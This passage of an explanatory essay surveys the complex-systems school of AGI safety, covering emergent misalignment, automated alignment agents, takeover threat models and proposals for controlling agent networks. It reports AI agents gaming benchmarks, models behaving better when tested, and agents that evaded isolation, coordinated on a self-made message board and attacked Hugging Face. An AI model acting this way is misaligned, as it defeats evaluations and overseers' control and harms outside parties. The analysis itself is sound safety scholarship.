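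Preference training doesn't require anyone to know which weights make an answer polite or dangerous, just as a thermostat doesn't need to predict the weather to keep a room warm. But unlike a thermostat, which keeps responding as the temperature changes, preference training mostly happens before people use the model, so it works only if what the model learns in training carries over to new situations.

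What a model learns from one task can also affect its behaviour elsewhere in ways nobody intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave language models extra training on the narrow task of writing code with security holes without telling the user. Afterwards the models sometimes behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, such as by giving harmful advice or saying that AIs should rule over people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It fits the complex-systems school's expectations well, because a small change had broad effects that the researchers hadn't worked out in advance.

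People may be able to forecast some of these effects, however. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the misalignment is broad but uneven, so a model answers some questions much worse than others. The researchers recorded models' internal activity on test questions before the narrow training, and found that it could help predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. The training and test questions also produced fairly similar changes inside the models. But when the researchers varied the training schedule, they found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better in general.

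### AI agents that correct other models

A more encouraging experiment tested whether trial and error could correct bad behaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception, complying with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, invented training methods, tried each one for about half an hour and shared their results.

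The agents' score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model was honest 60 per cent of the time and training raised this to 90 per cent, the method would score 0.75, because it achieved 30 of a possible 40 percentage points of improvement. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the scores, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities.

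The agents made steady progress on all ten failures, and their top method for each also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly kept working when an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. In an early study on a much more capable system, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples, and the trained version came close to the released model's scores on the same ten failures.

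Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, allowing up to eight hours per idea. The researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' best method was the highest scorer of roughly 150.

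The agents found these improvements by trying many variations and comparing the results, rather than by deriving them from the networks' mechanisms. Loosemore had recommended much the same method for building minds. The experiment is strong evidence that people can reduce a specific failure they can measure, even in a system they don't fully understand.

However, the improvement didn't generalise when the agents worked on only one benchmark. The researchers also detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, some made training data that imitated the benchmark, and some hid a step that broke the rules.

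Many safety problems have no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AIs doing research could fail on such problems even if none of them tries to sabotage the work. Their results might contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, so people would wrongly believe that a system was safe. Feedback also depends on seeing what a system is doing, and the UK AI Security Institute has reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

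### How much assurance do people need?

The formal arguments are strongest against the most demanding standard of control, which is a proof, before anyone runs a system, that it will never do harm. Undecidability means that no method can supply such a proof for every harmless program. If a capable AI is irreducible, nobody can get the proof from a short-cut that predicts everything the AI might do. Despite both arguments, people can still prove some narrower limits, such as that a program never alters a particular file.

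Statistical assurance doesn't require anyone to derive a system's behaviour in advance. If a system passes *n* independent trials without failing, people can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. So 3,000 successful trials put the rate below about one in 1,000, even if nobody knows how the system works. No theorem about undecidability or irreducibility prevents this, but the calculation assumes that the system stays the same and that the trials resemble real use. An open-ended system doesn't stay the same, and trials are misleading if a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test. The assurance may also be too weak for a widely used system, because a model that handles a billion requests a day and fails once in every 1,000 would fail a million times a day.

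People control many complicated things by correcting them after something goes wrong, as when manufacturers recall faulty cars or software companies issue patches. To do this with an AI, people have to notice the failure, survive it, and change or stop the system before it does something worse. Undecidability and irreducibility don't prevent any of that. Requisite variety could prevent it if the AI had more ways to evade its operators than they had ways to stop it, and open-endedness could if the AI changed faster than they could respond. Correction would also come too late if the first serious failure were irreversible, such as the release of a deadly engineered virus. The strong version of claim C therefore needs evidence about how powerful and fast a particular AI is, and how well its operators can watch and stop it, beyond the fact that nobody can derive its behaviour in advance.

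## What did the school recommend for safety?

Goertzel and Yudkowsky agreed that nobody had a proof that a powerful AI would be safe. Goertzel wanted to build one anyway and bring it up well, while Yudkowsky came to want an international ban. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen concluded that people should never build one, and Landgrebe and Smith saw no danger because they thought nobody could build one. Complexity alone doesn't support any of this advice. Those who think AGI is possible disagree mostly about whether the first serious failure will be small enough to survive and whether anyone will still be able to correct it.

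### Raise it well

Goertzel had worked with the Singularity Institute before he criticised it. In 2008 the institute and his company Novamente provided OpenCog's first funding, and he took the title of Director of Research at the institute, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. Two years later, many people influenced by the institute commented on his blog that they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. He replied in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010), which the think tank IEET also published.

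The "Scary Idea" is that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a proof of its safety will very probably cause human extinction. Goertzel said he had never seen a clear argument for this, so he put one together himself:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon lose them.
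3. Once an AGI is capable enough, it will probably improve itself extremely fast, in a "hard takeoff" that people have little hope of stopping.
4. Unless the AGI had a provably friendly design to begin with, the result will probably be a mind that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

He found the first step fairly plausible and doubted the rest. Human values have changed a great deal over history, which he took as a sign that they are robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person. He expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual.

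He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a real computer depends on current physics, which may be wrong, and nobody knows how to state "safe" as a precise mathematical goal. His third reason was the complex-systems premise, as he suspected that any highly intelligent system with a realistic amount of computing power would have "a nontrivial degree of fundamental unpredictability". He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it would have needed far too much computing power to run.

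Goertzel proposed building early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and studying their ethics as well as their thinking. Once researchers had a solid theory, humanity could decide whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. He worried more about malicious people misusing early AGIs than about a hard takeoff, and he thought delay would also do harm, because people were dying of diseases that AGI might help cure.

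This plan works only if early AGIs make only mistakes that people can recover from, the lessons from them apply to later AGIs, and people are able to pause and decide. But Goertzel wrote in the same essay that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress, and in 2012 he and Muehlhauser listed this among their points of agreement. If they were right, a pause was unlikely in practice.

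Readers of LessWrong, a forum where many of the institute's supporters wrote, argued about whether an AGI would have its own reasons to keep people around. One suggested that even an AGI that was better than people at everything would gain by trading with them. Suppose that in a day an AGI can design 100 chips or pick 100 baskets of fruit, and a person can design one chip or pick ten baskets. If the AGI picks ten baskets itself, it gives up ten chips. If it trades five chips for a person's ten baskets instead, it is five chips better off, and the person ends the day with five chips rather than the one he could have designed. Others answered that the AGI could do better by taking the person apart and building a faster fruit-picker from the material. Trade therefore protects people only if the AGI can't replace them, or if something else stops it from trying.

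In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel still held that nobody could rule out AGI causing human extinction. He named three things people could shape: the AGI's cognitive architecture, who owns and controls it, and the applications it learns from early on. He wanted it to learn from work in education, health care and science, not from maximising a company's profits or an army's success. He also wanted thousands or millions of people to help develop it and govern it. He feared that talk of doom would drive the work underground, or lead to regulation that gave control to a small elite.

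Goertzel's evidence for this programme is mostly analogies with children and open-source software. The programme remains untested because Hyperon isn't yet capable enough to show whether a good upbringing produces a good AGI.

Thórisson also opposed bans on research. In his interview with Muehlhauser, he said that a ban would have to hold in every country and that governments would struggle to enforce it. He preferred to regulate what people do with knowledge, through permits and inspections like those for explosives and uranium. He had written a software licence clause that forbids using a program for war, invasion of privacy or violations of human rights. His approach assumes that the danger comes from applying a technology rather than developing it. That is doubtful for AI agents, because in 2026 agents harmed outsiders while their developers were still testing them.

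### Stop before superintelligence

Goertzel accused Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. One of his readers pointed out that they make a narrower claim in their book. They say that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", but they leave open the possibility that people could build one safely with much better knowledge.

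*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, sets out Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning. Besides citing the opacity of trained networks, they argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to act as if it wants things, as a chess program acts as if it wants to win. These wants may differ from what its trainers intended, just as evolution favoured people who had children but left them with a craving for ice cream. In their view, a superintelligence with strange goals would have little reason to keep people around and would win any conflict with them. They therefore propose a treaty to monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence.

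To get from opacity to this conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares also need the premise that the first serious failure will be final, because people can test and correct systems they don't understand. They compare a superintelligence to a space probe, whose faults often show up only after launch, when nobody can reach it to make repairs. In their view, an AI weak enough to test safely is in "a different regime" from one that could kill everyone, so methods that worked on the weaker AI may fail on the stronger one.

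Kraus objects that the book doesn't make clear why there should be such a clean break. If AI improves gradually, each generation may teach people something useful about the next. Evolution also had no engineers who could pause it, check its progress and make changes. These are good objections to the certainty of the book's conclusion. But even without a clean break there could be danger, because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test can mislead its developers even if its abilities improve slowly.

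Kraus also suggests using AI to speed up safety research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to work out how to align a superintelligence would be too dangerous to trust. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers are some evidence against this, since they reduced bad behaviour in other models though they were nowhere near able to take over the world. But they worked on failures people can measure, while Yudkowsky and Soares were talking about problems where nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

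Thórisson's point about enforcement applies less to a treaty on chips, because governments can track factories and data centres more easily than ideas. Such a treaty would still have to cover every country that can make or buy the chips.

### Never build it

Landry and Ellen rule out superintelligence for good, even one whose designers had succeeded in giving it the right goals. Landry developed the technical argument, and Ellen explained it to AI safety researchers in several essays. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen calls complexity theory "core to the argument". The argument, which *Substrate Needs Convergence* introduces, runs roughly as follows:

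1. An AGI that could keep itself going without people would have a huge number of connected parts, including the mines, factories and power stations that supply it. The parts would change over time as the AGI learned and as machines replaced worn-out hardware.
2. These parts would affect their surroundings in more ways than any control system could detect and correct.
3. Some of the effects would happen to help the parts that caused them to last or multiply, so such parts would become more common.
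4. Machines need different conditions from living things. Metal lasts longer without oxygen or moisture, for example, while people need both.
5. Over a long time, the machines would change the Earth to suit themselves, until nothing organic could live there.

*The convergent dynamic we missed* describes a process of selection that could kill people even if nothing wants them dead. Parts spread because of what they do, as Ray's parasites spread in Tierra without any plan. Bostrom and Yudkowsky worry instead about an AI that plans to acquire resources because resources help with almost any goal.

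Selection needs variation, which can come from copying errors or from deliberate changes. One objection is that engineers can make copying errors extremely rare. If a machine stores three copies of its code and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any copy, a majority vote will get that bit wrong only about three times in a trillion, and more copies would make errors rarer still. But extra copies don't prevent deliberate changes. A learning system changes its own code, and a self-sufficient one would redesign its hardware too.

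The second step is easier to attack. A controller can notice that the air has less oxygen than last year, and act on it, without tracing every effect of every part. In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a reader argued that a superintelligence should be able to control its own parts more easily than people can, and that the argument holds only if it can't control them. Will Petillo, who had written the essay as a neutral summary of Landry and Ellen's case, replied that this disputes how serious the control problems are, not whether they exist. He was right, but the argument depends on how serious they are.

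Landry and Ellen could answer that selection would also favour any part that escaped the controller. Something like this happens in the human body, where any of trillions of cells can mutate and start multiplying at the body's expense. The body detects and kills most such cells, but cancer often develops eventually. Better defences help, though. Elephants have many more cells than people but seem to get cancer less often, partly because they have extra copies of a gene that makes damaged cells destroy themselves.

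The analogy suggests that control can hold for a long time against constant selection, and longer with good design. It doesn't show that control could last forever, which Landry and Ellen deny. Their argument identifies a real hazard in handing the Earth's industry to machines, but it doesn't prove that the hazard is unavoidable. Whether it can be avoided depends on how fast harmful variants arise and how fast a controller can remove them.

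### Manage it as a hazardous system

Landgrebe and Smith need no plan for a hostile AGI, because they think there will never be one. But their argument offers no reassurance about systems they would call narrow, and a narrow system that can break into computer networks is still dangerous.

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued that deep networks are complex systems, and so are the companies that build them and the research community that studies them. Their safety advice applies to all three. People have long experience of running other hazardous complex systems, such as power plants and aircraft, and accident investigators in those industries have mostly stopped looking for a single root cause. After a factory fire, for instance, they might find several factors that each made the fire worse, though none explains it alone: someone had propped open a fire door, staff ignored the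 alarm because it had gone off falsely all month, and managers had cut inspections to meet a deadline.

Hendrycks and Woodside therefore distrusted any single solution to AI safety. They recommended several layers of defence, in case one fails, and support for many lines of research. They also considered factors that safety researchers often leave out, such as a company's safety budget, the pressure of competition, and above all its safety culture. They thought that studying a network's structure could not reveal every way it might fail, so people would have to find most failures through testing and experience.

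Several of their lessons came from *The Systems Bible*, John Gall's book of maxims about how systems go wrong. Such maxims are useful warnings but weak evidence. One is that a large system doesn't behave like a smaller version of itself, yet OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller models.

The approach works by learning from failures, so like Goertzel's, it assumes that people will survive the early ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that assumption. A company that spends time and money on safety may also fall behind one that doesn't, and a good culture inside one company won't solve that problem without rules that apply to its competitors.

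Jacob Steinhardt, in whose lab Hendrycks did his PhD, took up the same theme in *Complex systems are hard to control*. He warned that straightforward attempts to control complex adaptive systems, from ecosystems to financial markets, lead to unintended consequences, and he proposed safety measures that account for this. The *Complex Systems* chapter of Hendrycks's AI safety textbook (2024) also covers the side effects of intervening in such systems.

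### Are many agents safer than one?

Goertzel wrote that decentralised development is "technically safer", for reasons similar to those that often make open-source software safer than closed software. He thought an AGI would be less likely to have a narrow and destructive goal if many different people contributed to it and governed it.

Open-source programs can be safer because anyone can read the code, find a mistake and publish a correction. The comparison only partly holds for open models, because reading a model's weights doesn't reveal its faults in the same way, and people who want the dangerous version can keep using it after someone publishes a safer one.

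Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) treat the question in more detail in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI. They call this "patchwork AGI". For example, four agents could together write a financial report that none of them could write alone. One would ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them, and then combine the results.

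A group of AI agents may cause harm that nobody could predict by studying each agent separately. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between checking that each agent is safe and being sure that the whole system is safe. Most safety methods, including preference training, deal with one model at a time.

Even so, Tomašev and colleagues think that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI. Its agents have to exchange messages, goods and payments, which people can record, tax, slow down or block, whereas a single AGI's reasoning is hidden inside it. They propose four layers of defence: the rules of a market in which agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation. In this market, every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner. Agents would deposit a bond before taking on risky work and lose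 it if they did harm. Circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, would halt trading if activity suddenly surged.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. A market is useful only if it affects the outside world, and every channel that lets it do so is also a possible escape route. There may be far too many transactions for people to check. Agents might learn to collude without communicating, as pricing algorithms can. The scheme also needs a central authority to keep the register and enforce the rules, and powerful people or the agents themselves might capture it. This is close to Goertzel's fear about regulation, but Tomašev and colleagues conclude that people must guard the central authority rather than do without one.

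An earlier paper on the same idea, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), noted that agent economies could arise spontaneously as well as by design. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI formed a large organisation that nobody had planned. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated it for the evaluator METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated. Unintended flaws in the test made some of their tasks impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, agents discovered that others were running at the same time, and one set up a message board.

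More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually took part, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked.

The agents divided up the work. One became the main coordinator and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. The agents also developed conventions such as "HOLD" and "VETO" for managing joint projects. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

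This is strong evidence that a group of agents can organise itself quickly and gain abilities that its members lack, but weaker evidence that safe agents can form a dangerous group, because these agents weren't safe individually. Many had set out to cheat before they found the board, and agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their tasks. A good test of single agents might have revealed their willingness to do this, though probably not the scale of what followed.

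The incident also exposes a weakness in DeepMind's proposal. Agents in a market are easier to govern if they use the channels that people watch, but OpenAI's agents made their own channel out of a service meant for something else. The record of their messages helped investigators afterwards but didn't prevent the attack. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

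Wijk and colleagues' work also had limits. They spent only six days at OpenAI, lacked a small part of the relevant activity, and had so much text to go through that they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

The result weakens Goertzel's argument but doesn't refute it. It shows that a large number of agents isn't a safeguard in itself, but these agents all worked for one company on the same test, and many had the same reason to cheat. Goertzel was arguing for a variety of owners and purposes, which might have made it harder for so many agents to pursue the same goal at once. However, because OpenAI ran all of the agents, it could hand over more than a thousand transcripts. In an open network with thousands of owners, there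 might be nobody who has the whole record or can stop every agent. It is still unknown whether variety would make up for that, and Goertzel's confidence that decentralisation is safer goes well beyond the evidence.

### How much influence did the school have?

Goertzel recommended in 2010 that researchers build AI systems, study how they behave and adjust the next ones, which is roughly what AI companies now do. This doesn't show that he influenced them, because he wrote at the time that most AI researchers already agreed with something like his plan, and the companies had commercial reasons to follow it. They also left out his most cautious step, reaching a solid theory before deciding whether to go further.

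The school has had little visible direct influence on safety research. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Gabriel Axel Montes and Goertzel, but only as one of several sources for the idea that AGI might be distributed. They give more space to Eric Drexler, who argued in the same year that superintelligent abilities would probably come from many limited services working together.

Hendrycks has done more than anyone in the AGI school to bring complexity into mainstream AI safety, and he seems to have got the idea from outside the school. The reading list for his textbook chapter includes the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, the systems analyst Donella Meadows, Gall's maxims and Richard Cook's work on how complex systems fail, but nothing by Goertzel, Loosemore or Thórisson. A reading list for students isn't a full account of his influences, so this is weak evidence at most. Steinhardt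 in turn credits Hendrycks.

The school's members may have mattered more as opponents. Goertzel's complaint that nobody had written down a clear argument for the Scary Idea set off a long discussion on LessWrong, and within days someone posted a list of what the Singularity Institute ought to publish. It is hard to say how much this affected what the institute wrote later. Landry and Ellen seem to have had less success, and Ellen has said that alignment researchers don't deeply understand what complexity theory implies.
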